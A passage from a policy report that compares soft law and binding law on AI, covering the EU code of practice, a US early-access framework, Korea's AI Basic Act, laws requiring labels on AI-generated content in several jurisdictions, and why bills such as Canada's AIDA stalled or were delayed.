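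Signing a code of practice gives a developer only partial protection. Article 55 of the Act lets developers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but Schwab and colleagues stress that this is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which requires an authority to assume that a company complies unless there is evidence to the contrary. Only harmonised standards, which the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create that presumption. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

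The Act originally also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union, which would have extended it beyond the companies that chose to sign. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, removed this power on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect". The Act's reference to the code still gives it some legal weight, but the quickest way to turn it into a rule for everybody is gone.

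Companies behaved as if signing the code mattered. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that signs one chapter has to find its own way of showing that it complies with the duties in the others. Where an ethical commitment appears in the code therefore matters almost as much as whether it appears at all. The AI Office can check whether signatories carry out a named measure they have promised, but non-human welfare is an example in a list, which signatories only have to consider.

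### Contracts, licences and professional discipline

A government can impose requirements on its suppliers and agencies without passing a law. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but its 2026 guideline on government use of generative AI imposes tests on suppliers through procurement check sheets. Schwab and colleagues report that the guideline calls for checks before a system goes into use and again after any major update to the model. The Australian state of New South Wales uses a circular to make its AI assessment framework mandatory for government agencies. The framework's questions include whether people can shut a system down without it resisting and whether it shows signs of deception.

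This route works quickly because the buyer can refuse to buy, but it binds only companies that sell to that buyer. A company that sells nothing to the Japanese government can ignore the check sheets, and a new government can rewrite them without parliament's approval.

Regulators that issue licences have a similar advantage. Schwab and colleagues found five documents on AI in financial services. None creates a statutory duty, but the researchers coded 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable soft law because most came from an authority that already supervises the firms. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This guidance is formally soft law, but experts told the researchers that a bank could lose its licence for ignoring it.

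Duties imposed through an existing regulator reflect what it already oversees. If a supervisor requires reports of fraud, service failures and data breaches, an AI system that gives customers bad but lawful advice may not trigger any report. Schwab and colleagues see this as the main weakness of working through sector regulators. It would especially hinder new commitments, because few existing regulators will have a power that fits them. An animal welfare inspectorate is one of the few bodies that could make a clause like Serbia's binding this way, but only where its legislation already covers the harm.

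Principles on AI can also gain force through professional discipline. Coghlan and colleagues cite the American Bar Association and Australia's regulator of health practitioners as bodies that have issued such principles. In a 2024 formal opinion, the bar association explained that lawyers who use generative AI still owe their clients competence and confidentiality, and must not mislead a court. The opinion is advisory, but state authorities can discipline lawyers for breaking the underlying rules.

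The penalty therefore comes from the older duty. In 2023, a year before the opinion appeared, a federal judge in New York used an ordinary rule of civil procedure to fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Guidance of this kind makes an old duty more precise, but it can't easily create a new one, because a disciplinary panel has to find that the professional broke a rule.

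### The "voluntary" American framework

The United States gained strong control over the release of new models while formally rejecting regulation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up voluntary government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before their wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order imposes no mandatory licences or permits, and that Trump put off signing a broader version in May after reported calls from technology leaders.

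Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of one of them, Claude Fable 5, and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. By then OpenAI had agreed, under pressure from the administration, to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

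Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the OpenAI case as settling whether Anthropic had been singled out. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, also calls the result a de facto licensing system. The description is partly fair, since two leading developers have had to wait for officials before they could sell a product freely. But the system gives companies less than a licensing law would, because such a law normally sets out who needs a licence, what an applicant must show and how to appeal against a refusal. The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether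 it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The American case is hard to place on Abbott and colleagues' scale. The framework itself creates no legal obligation, its precision is unknown, and officials interpret it themselves. Companies appear to comply because the government has other, fully binding powers, such as export controls, and has shown it will use them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes this reliance on broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rules as the administration's preferred way of governing.

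The framework has changed companies' behaviour even though no statute, regulation or treaty requires them to give officials early access. That makes it fast, but a new president could drop it in a day, and a company that felt strong enough could test whether the government would really retaliate. The threat of export controls would also work poorly for most ethical principles. These controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy interests, so the government could plausibly threaten to use them over models that could help hackers, but not over a failure to explain decisions to welfare claimants.

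### How many rules bind anyone?

Schwab and colleagues studied rules on general-purpose AI in 20 "middle-power" jurisdictions, with data up to 30 July 2026. They sorted 101 documents into four tiers: hard law, soft law, strategies, and non-binding texts such as bills that have not passed. Only 20 of the documents are hard law, and these contain 85 of the 382 provisions, the 22% cited earlier. The EU accounts for 26 of the 85 and Brazil for 18. About half of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

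They then graded the wording of each provision separately from the document that contains it, which is the most useful feature of the method. A provision might recommend, require, forbid or permit something. The two grades often don't match. The study found 94 provisions worded as requirements, with terms such as "must", and most of them were outside hard law, like the "must" in Serbia's guidelines.

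The other 181 provisions on conduct are worded more softly, as recommendations. The researchers count 55 of these as enforceable because the body that issued them has enforcement powers. Elsewhere they state that only 32 recommendations have any enforcement route, so 55 is probably too high. Even if 55 is right, more than two-thirds of the recommendations depend on voluntary compliance.

Binding provisions also often place no duty on the companies that build the models. The United Kingdom has 12, more than any jurisdiction in the study except the EU and Brazil. All 12 are in two statutes, on online safety and on crime, and none places a duty on a developer of general-purpose AI. Japan has no binding provisions, but the study's Japanese interviewee said that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". By the study's own account, its tiers record legal form and not what people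 do, and the Japanese case would have gone unnoticed without an interview. The 22% is therefore a reasonable measure of how much has become binding, but not of how many rules have an effect.

### Korea's soft principles under a binding law

Of the 20 jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study, which leaves out the United States and China, only the EU and South Korea have passed a general AI law that places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A decree under the Act applies the strictest duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations if they are also state of the art and could cause severe harm. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, so a model between the two thresholds would usually face the stricter European duties but not the Korean ones. Penalties differ even more.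 Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

On 24 August 2026 the Korean government announced a set of AI ethics principles that have no legal force. The set contains three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles, which closely resemble the common international list. A report by 정 (2026), *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정*, explains that the government drew them up under Article 27 of the Basic Act and that they succeed the ethics standards of 2020.

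Korea went from soft standards to a statute, and then used the statute to produce more soft principles. Critics doubted the value of these principles. In Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a university centre on AI policy, says "there are no sanctions for not following them". An industry official says companies would have to do what the principles ask anyway.

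But the principles may be useful in ways the statute isn't, because they address users and public bodies as well as companies, and they warn against relying too much on AI, which a law could hardly forbid. The ministry presents them as a foundation for standards in particular sectors, not a replacement for existing laws, according to Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (2026). It plans to follow them with case studies and checklists. The critics' description will be fair if the checklists never appear or only repeat the principles as questions.

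Schwab and colleagues found that Korea's Act and its decree create no channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The only reporting rule they found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, though the government was consulting on a further rule in July. The EU made such reporting a statutory duty, but Korea has left it to soft law, a worrying gap that matters more than the additional principles do.

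### Does soft law prepare binding law or replace it?

Abbott and Snidal (2000) explain why governments that could make binding agreements often choose softer ones. Binding agreements take longer to negotiate because everybody knows the wording will matter later. They also take away some of governments' control over their own affairs, especially if a court can interpret the text. When governments are unsure how a problem will develop, a soft agreement lets them learn before they commit. It also makes compromise easier between states with different interests and power. Abbott and Snidal think soft law sometimes leads to hard law but is often the better choice in its own right.

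Much of the record on AI fits this account. The OECD took about a year to agree on its principles, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Council of Europe's convention is binding in form, and its drafters made it acceptable by letting each party decide how to treat companies. Uncertainty also explains why governments keep revising their soft texts, as the OECD and Korea have done.

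The account is less convincing for documents that a single government issues. Abbott and Snidal wrote about agreements between states, which give up some independence when they accept a treaty. A government that passes a law at home gives up much less, since it usually has the majority to amend it. If it prefers guidelines, the reason is more likely to be opposition from industry, a crowded parliamentary timetable or a wish to appear active. Whatever the reason, the government may officially justify the choice as a way to learn.

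A practical test of whether a government is learning is whether it has arranged to collect evidence from the soft text and whether somebody is waiting to use it. The EU did both. Its expert group piloted the checklist, and the Commission reported the results in the white paper and then drafted the law. Serbia's guidelines also have a questionnaire, but no authority checks the answers. Serbia also lacks a timetable for binding rules, which is Floridi's criterion.

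Even in the EU, the soft text alone did not produce the decision to legislate. In July 2019, three months after the guidelines appeared, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the ethical implications of AI as part of her bid to become Commission president. Her promise came partly from the debate that the guidelines were part of, but also from the EU's experience with data protection and its wish to avoid 27 different national laws. The guidelines contributed more clearly to the content of the law. They gave officials a list of requirements that companies had already tried to apply, which shortened the argument over what a law should contain.

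Tracing a law back to the guidelines that preceded it also makes soft law look more productive than it is. Hundreds of guidelines existed by the time the Act entered into force, and most led to nothing comparable. In Britain, 14 of the 16 documents that Schwab and colleagues found are not hard law, and the two statutes don't regulate developers. These figures are consistent with Floridi's view that guidelines can delay legislation, but equally consistent with a government that prefers to leave AI to existing regulators. A survey of the rules in force at one date can't show which laws a country would have passed without its guidelines.

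The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that soft law shapes the content of a statute more reliably than it prompts a government to pass one. If so, a campaign for a new principle benefits most from a soft text when a government has already decided to legislate or soon will. The principle also has to be in a form that drafters can use. The EU's 2019 guidelines listed environmental well-being and human oversight as equals, but only human oversight could become a product feature that an inspector can check.

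## How did labelling AI-generated content become a legal duty?

One part of the transparency principle became law unusually fast. In 2019, several ethics guidelines included the idea that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. By the end of 2026, a wider version that also covers AI-generated images, sound and video was binding in China, South Korea, India, Vietnam and the EU.

### From talking machines to synthetic video

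The guidelines of 2018 to 2021 were mostly about conversations with AI. The EU's expert group wrote that an AI system should not pass itself off as human, and the OECD wanted people to know when they were interacting with AI. In its Recommendation, UNESCO asked states to make sure users can tell a living being from a system that imitates one. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) lists the OECD and UNESCO texts and the Council of Europe's convention as international standards on transparency.

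Some lawmakers were already ahead of the guidelines. A 2018 California law forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people into buying something or to influence their vote. From January 2020, China required a conspicuous label on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that people could mistake for a real person or event. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act also included a duty to disclose deepfakes. In January 2023, new Chinese rules on "deep synthesis" made providers of these tools responsible for visible and hidden labels.

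The best-known voluntary promises came later. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House they would develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content. In October the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, asked developers to do the same "where technically feasible" in a code of conduct. The usual account, in which companies promise something and governments then make it compulsory, therefore doesn't fit China at all and fits the EU only in part.

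The EU's 2021 proposal contained no duty to put hidden marks on AI output. Negotiators added one after companies had promised to mark their output and before reaching agreement in December 2023, so the timing is consistent with the promises having influenced the law. The final text requires marks that are reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The G7's qualifier is close to this one, but such wording is so common in law that the resemblance is weak evidence of copying. California turned a similar promise into law in September 2024.

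### Who has to label what

The table lists the rules in order of the date they were due to apply.

| Place | Who must act | What they must label | How | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of AI tools, online platforms and users | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Visible label where content could mislead the public; hidden label in the file | None of its own; agencies apply other laws | 1 September 2025 |
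| South Korea | Businesses that offer AI products or services | Output of generative AI, with stricter rules for deepfakes | Visible label, or a hidden one plus a notice; deepfakes need a clear notice or label | Up to 30 million won, but no fines for at least a year | 22 January 2026 |
| India | Online platforms and tools | Realistic synthetic audio, images and video | Prominent label and permanent metadata | Loss of legal protection for what users post | 20 February 2026 |
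| Vietnam | Providers and organisations using AI | Audio, images and video; text that could mislead about real events | Hidden mark from the provider; notice or label from the user organisation | Left to a government decree | 1 March 2026, later for existing systems |
| EU | Providers and organisations using AI | All synthetic output; deepfakes; some published text | Hidden mark from the provider; disclosure by the user organisation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from existing systems |
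| California | Generative AI providers with over a million monthly users | Images, audio and video | Hidden mark, and the option of a visible one | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026, moved from January |

China's system covers the most steps between an AI tool and its audience. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), platforms must check the metadata (descriptive information) stored with uploaded files. If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If only the uploader declares it, the platform tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. App stores must also check the labelling of AI apps before listing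 them. A compulsory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on the same day as the *Methods*.

The EU divides the labelling duty between the company that makes the tool and the organisation that uses it. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public must disclose this unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written article without a label once an editor has checked it. The duty to mark AI output also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

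Korean law places duties on businesses that supply AI, not on the people who use it. The law firm Shin & Kim explains in a newsletter that a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora has no labelling duty because they are a user. A film company that buys AI-generated effects normally has no such duty either. In the EU, both could be required to disclose a deepfake, although purely personal use is exempt.

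Under Article 43 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, the government can fine a company directly for not telling customers in advance that a product uses AI, but it can fine a company for a missing label only if the company disobeys an order to correct the problem. Two accounts of these penalties differ, and each is partly right. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failure to notify users as a ground for a fine, while Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports fines only for companies that ignore a correction order.

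India has no separate AI law and instead amended its existing rules for online platforms. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* reports that the ministry published the change on 10 February 2026, ten days before it took effect. The definition in Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) covers audio and visual material, so it leaves out plain text. According to Vision IAS's *Government notified the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2026), large social media platforms that break the rules lose their "safe harbour", the protection that normally stops people from suing them over users' posts. Losing it could cost a large platform far more than a Korean fine.

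The EU's only postponement of its labelling rules came in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave AI generators already on the market four more months to add hidden marks. The same regulation postponed the duties on high-risk AI by 16 months for some systems and 12 for others.

### What caused the spread?

Elections can't be the general cause of labelling duties, because China acted first and has no competitive national elections. Many of the fears about deepfakes in 2023 and 2024 concerned voters, but elections mattered more to other kinds of rule. In December 2023, for example, Korea's parliament banned election deepfakes outright in the 90 days before a vote, a year before it passed its labelling duty.

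Deepfake scandals fit the Indian case better. A fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry in November 2023, and the government began to warn platforms about deepfakes, but it took more than two years to make labels compulsory. Scandals also often lead governments to choose punishment instead. The Inter-Parliamentary Union records that Chile increased penalties for psychological violence against women that involves AI, Colombia did so for identity fraud, and Cyprus prohibited the spread of AI imitations of people without their consent. A scandal can explain why a government acts but not why it chooses labelling, since these countries had similar worries and chose different remedies.

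The duty to label AI-generated content predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it did not begin with governments reacting independently to that release. China had published its draft rules on deep synthesis in January 2022, and the EU's proposal was even older. ChatGPT probably did widen the duty, since the EU added its marking requirement afterwards and the Korean and Indian rules also came later.

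Better watermarking may have made lawmakers more willing to demand hidden marks. Google introduced its SynthID watermark in August 2023 and has been working on it with Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and others, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). However, visible labels need no new technology. China's hidden labels rely on ordinary file metadata, and its measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Better watermarking can therefore explain part of the EU's rule, but not why labelling began.

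The best evidence of copying is the wording of the laws. The EU's Article 50 relaxes the rule on deepfakes for artistic works, where disclosure must not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Korea's law has the same exception, and in Shin & Kim's English summary, the label must not interfere with "the exhibition or enjoyment of the content". *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) describes the exception in the text that EU governments approved in May 2024. Korea enacted its law the following January, so the dates are consistent with Korea copying the EU. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, also sees European influence on the Korean transparency rules. Vietnam's law has a similar exception for films and art. California's legislature moved the start date of its law to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to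 apply.

China's rules have a separate history. According to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025), the 2025 measures implement duties from earlier Chinese regulations. Like China's, India's rules rely on permanent metadata and checks by platforms, but any government that regulates through platforms might arrive at these. Without shared wording or a statement from an Indian official, there is no good reason to call this copying.

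Most plausibly, China and the EU developed the duty separately, Korea and Vietnam took much of theirs from the EU, and India responded mainly to domestic problems. Only a handful of places have adopted such rules, too few for the statistical test of diffusion.

The choice of legal instrument also helps to explain how quickly labelling became a duty. China's agencies and India's ministry used powers they already had, so neither needed a vote on a new statute. India went from a draft in October 2025 to binding rules in four months, as DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) shows, and China took about a year. The EU and Korea added labelling to much larger AI laws they were already going to pass. The EU took more than five years from proposal to application.

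Even so, labelling is well short of the tipping-point threshold of about 64 states. The table lists 31 countries, and 27 of them are EU members bound by one joint decision.

### Are companies complying?

In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig found that only a minority of 50 widely used image generators had adequate watermarking before the European and Chinese duties applied.

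Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, SenseTime and the video platform Douyin were among the Chinese companies that introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools when the rules took effect. Zhipu AI's chatbot began to display a notice and to add a disclaimer to any text that users copy. These examples show that large firms responded, but not what share of AI-generated content online has a label. The measures also leave a gap, because a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

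In Korea, there is little pressure to comply while the government is imposing no fines. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Shin & Kim add that the law does not penalise anyone other than an AI business for removing a watermark. A bill before the National Assembly would place a labelling duty on advertisers.

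The EU's figures measure willingness to comply, since the last part of the duty took effect only on 2 December. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to its voluntary code on AI-generated content by 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed, but Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. The total slightly overstates support for the code, because local offices of two agencies, McCann and Universal Media, account for 14 of the signatures.

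Meta's signature is more significant than the total because Meta had refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI a year earlier. It evidently found labelling easier to accept than that code's wider duties. Google signed both, though PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines* (2026) describes parts of Google's announcement as openly critical of the EU's rules.

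### Do labels work?

A label can tell people where content came from without helping them judge whether it is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested this in two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants seemed to assume that no human had supervised the writing.

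The experiments support the EU's decision to exempt text that an editor has checked, since labelling it would probably make readers doubt accurate reporting. They also suggest that labels do little to protect readers from a convincing lie. The experiments tested headlines, though, and a label on a fake video of a politician might work better, because it would correct viewers' mistaken belief that the event happened.

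The larger problem is content without a label. People who want to deceive others have no reason to add one, and they can use software they run themselves. Screenshots also lose any label stored in a file's metadata. If audiences learn to expect labels on everything artificial, they may trust unlabelled fakes more. China's rule on suspected content is the most serious attempt to deal with this, but it depends on detection software that will sometimes be wrong, and people whose genuine videos are marked as suspected AI may have trouble proving they are real. Platform rules also don't protect people from phone calls that use a cloned voice.

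### Did it spread because it asks so little?

Labelling may have become law because the duty is easy to state and easy to obey. A company can add a line under a chat window in an afternoon without changing what its system does. India's rules provide some support for this explanation. The draft would have required labels to cover at least a tenth of an image, but the final version requires only a label that people can easily notice, according to Deccan Herald's *Government tightens rules on AI-generated, deepfake content*. Governments seem to have made the duty lighter where it would have been harder to meet.

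The objection is weaker for hidden watermarks and platform checks. A watermark has to survive cropping and compression, and a platform with millions of uploads needs a system to inspect them. Korean startups complained that even their country's mild rules went too far, according to eWeek's *South Korea Passes ‘World’s First’ Law to Label AI-Generated Content*.

The EU delayed some of the AI Act's other transparency duties for longer than labelling. Article 50, on notices and labels, applied on schedule apart from the four-month extension, so loan applicants in the EU now have the right to know that a bank's chatbot is a machine. Articles 12 and 13, on logs and instructions for high-risk systems, were due on the same day for uses such as credit scoring, but will not apply to them until December 2027. The EU's official reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.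 Officials published the labelling code in June 2026, less than two months before the deadline, which suggests that labelling was easier to specify.

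## Why do some commitments stall or get withdrawn?

Several places made labelling a legal duty within a few years, but many other commitments on AI have stopped short of law or been delayed or cancelled after a government adopted them. Since 2022, a Canadian bill has died in committee, an American president has revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, and the EU has postponed its main duties on high-risk AI. Opponents often succeeded by waiting, withholding a signature or pointing out that a technical standard wasn't ready, and rarely had to argue that the principle was wrong.

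### The advantages of defending what exists

Campaigners for a new norm have to show that the present arrangement causes a problem and that their proposal would solve it. Defenders of the existing order, whom Bloomfield calls "antipreneurs", need to defeat only one of these claims. They can dismiss the warnings as alarmist, or accept the problem but object that the remedy is untested. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that even an idea that has plainly failed usually survives unless a credible replacement with some support already exists.

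Institutions often add to this advantage. Many require consensus or a large majority to change anything, and international courts often need a state's consent to hear a case against it. Defenders can therefore stop a new norm from building up precedents. They can also send a proposal to a hostile committee, reopen a settled debate or refuse to fund the body that would apply the norm. When the UN Secretary-General asked in 2007 for a small office to promote the "responsibility to protect" populations from atrocities, resistance in the UN's budget committee delayed the money until 2010.

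In whaling, the voting rules favor whichever side is defending the existing quotas. The International Whaling Commission can change its quotas only by a three-quarters majority. Opponents of whaling recruited sympathetic countries, which raised the membership from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and then won a vote to set commercial quotas at zero. After that, the whaling countries needed a three-quarters majority to reverse the decision. Bloomfield estimates that Japan would have to bring in about 45 new members, given 89 existing members who were roughly evenly divided. But 45 would produce only a two-thirds majority, and Japan would need about 89 new members to reach three-quarters. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

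Some resisters are open to change. "Creative resisters" accept a small change to keep most of the existing order, while "competitor entrepreneurs" agree that a new norm is needed but want a different one. Both types appear in AI policy, where there is usually no specific rule to begin with, so anyone who prefers having no rule benefits from any delay.

### How established norms weaken

Norms can also decay after most states have accepted them. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six cases to study what happens when the challengers are stronger than a norm's defenders. They conclude that the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its context is. A precise norm can't be adapted when the context changes, so it disappears. A vague norm in a stable context survives, but governments reinterpret it to cover less.

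*Why norms rarely die* disputes the idea that norms die. It re-examines four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and finds that they became obsolete, changed or gave way to other norms. It argues that norms belong to larger structures of rules, which can support a norm through long periods when governments break it. The disagreement is partly about words, because a norm that has narrowed until it forbids almost nothing counts as "modified" on one account and nearly dead on the other.

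Norms also tend to weaken when challengers deny their basic validity, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues find in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). Norms stay robust when the dispute is only about how to apply them, provided it doesn't become permanent. According to HSFK's *The Link between Contestation and Norm Robustness*, the book compares four current disputes, including those over torture and whaling, with the historical cases of privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Bloomfield had criticised an earlier version of this argument because disputes about application can seriously damage a young norm. If opponents successfully argue in each case that the norm doesn't apply, it never gains a precedent.

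How strong a norm looks also depends on what researchers measure. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that some researchers look at a norm's legal status, some at compliance and others at government endorsement, and that their conclusions often conflict. Bloomfield's criticism is the most relevant to AI because most AI commitments are less than ten years old. Few are established enough to decay, so the usual question is why they never took hold.

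### A bill lapses: Canada

Canada was early with an AI strategy, but its attempt at a general AI law failed. According to *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025), the government introduced the bill in June 2022. The bill, known as AIDA, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The government placed it inside Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy.

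Bill C-27 reached a House of Commons committee on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), and never left committee. In November 2024 the committee confirmed it would not resume studying the bill before February 2025. Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* reports that the committee still had a long list of amendments to consider and that the parties were divided on critical issues, such as a proposed privacy tribunal.

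Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) died without being voted down when the Governor General ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025 at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains that this step, called prorogation, ends every pending bill.

Prorogation was the immediate cause, but the bill was vulnerable because it had already spent more than two and a half years in Parliament. Part of the delay came from combining privacy and AI in one bill, which meant that a dispute over a privacy tribunal also held up the AI rules. The law firm McInnes Cooper (2025) adds that AIDA's inclusion surprised many people and that many considered the lack of significant consultation beforehand a serious problem. Earlier consultation could have settled some of the objections that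 the government had to deal with in committee.

The same party won the April 2025 election under a new leader, Mark Carney, and has returned to the subject through separate measures. In June 2026 it published a new AI strategy, which critics said still lacked teeth (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*). Two bills date from the same weeks, one on privacy and one requiring social media platforms to ban children under 16 (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies*). The government's legislation also includes measures on chatbots, such as protocols for conversations about suicide, which safety advocates called a "first step" (Global News, 2026, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*). In September the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech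 super-regulator “with teeth”*).

The newer proposals address harms with an identifiable victim, often a child, while AIDA addressed a category that Parliament hadn't defined. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's expectation that norms against harm to vulnerable people do best.

### A new government revokes: the United States

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government, and it set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It also told the national standards institute, NIST, to write guidelines for developers.

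President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised during the campaign. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new administration asked agencies to rescind what they had done under the old order and adopted a new one focused on American dominance in AI. It also notes that no federal law or regulation applied to systems such as large language models, so Congress had not written the reporting duty into law. This was the quickest reversal among the cases here because a president can replace an executive order by signing another.

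Some of the content survived. The administration's April 2025 guidance for federal agencies still required testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks also stayed in place. In June 2026, Trump's order on early government access to frontier models revived the idea that officials should examine powerful systems before the public can use them, this time for national security reasons and on a formally voluntary basis.

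This is the kind of modification that *Why norms rarely die* describes, but the change was substantial. An unpublished framework backed by the threat of export controls replaced developers' published duty to report.

### A duty is postponed: the EU's high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

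The European Commission originally proposed that the duties start once technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that legislators rejected the link to standards and fixed those dates. Companies can plan for a definite date, but the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators intervene a second time.

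The European Union officially attributed the delay to late standards and unready national authorities, but industry had also campaigned for it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause.

Those who wanted to keep the original dates were now defending existing law, so under Bloomfield's theory, they should have had the advantage. The duties would have started automatically if the Parliament and the governments had failed to agree. But the rules were not yet established in practice, since no company had been required to comply and no court had interpreted them. And because the standards were missing, even supporters of the Act had a reason to accept a delay.

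Some of the changes do more than delay the new duties. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same system afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A firm that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could still be selling it to new private customers years later. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer products will count as containing high-risk AI. Providers and users of AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

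The same regulation also made parts of the Act stricter by banning systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, adds that the new prohibitions cover child sexual abuse material. National Law Review (2026) warns companies against treating the regulation as a general pause. Legislators banned practices with obvious victims while delaying duties whose benefits are harder to see.

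### Signatures withheld: Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

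The statement was not legally binding, so neither government was avoiding a legal duty. The American refusal was consistent with US domestic policy. The British explanation is harder to assess, because a government that only wanted to stay close to Washington would also have refused and might have given the same reason.

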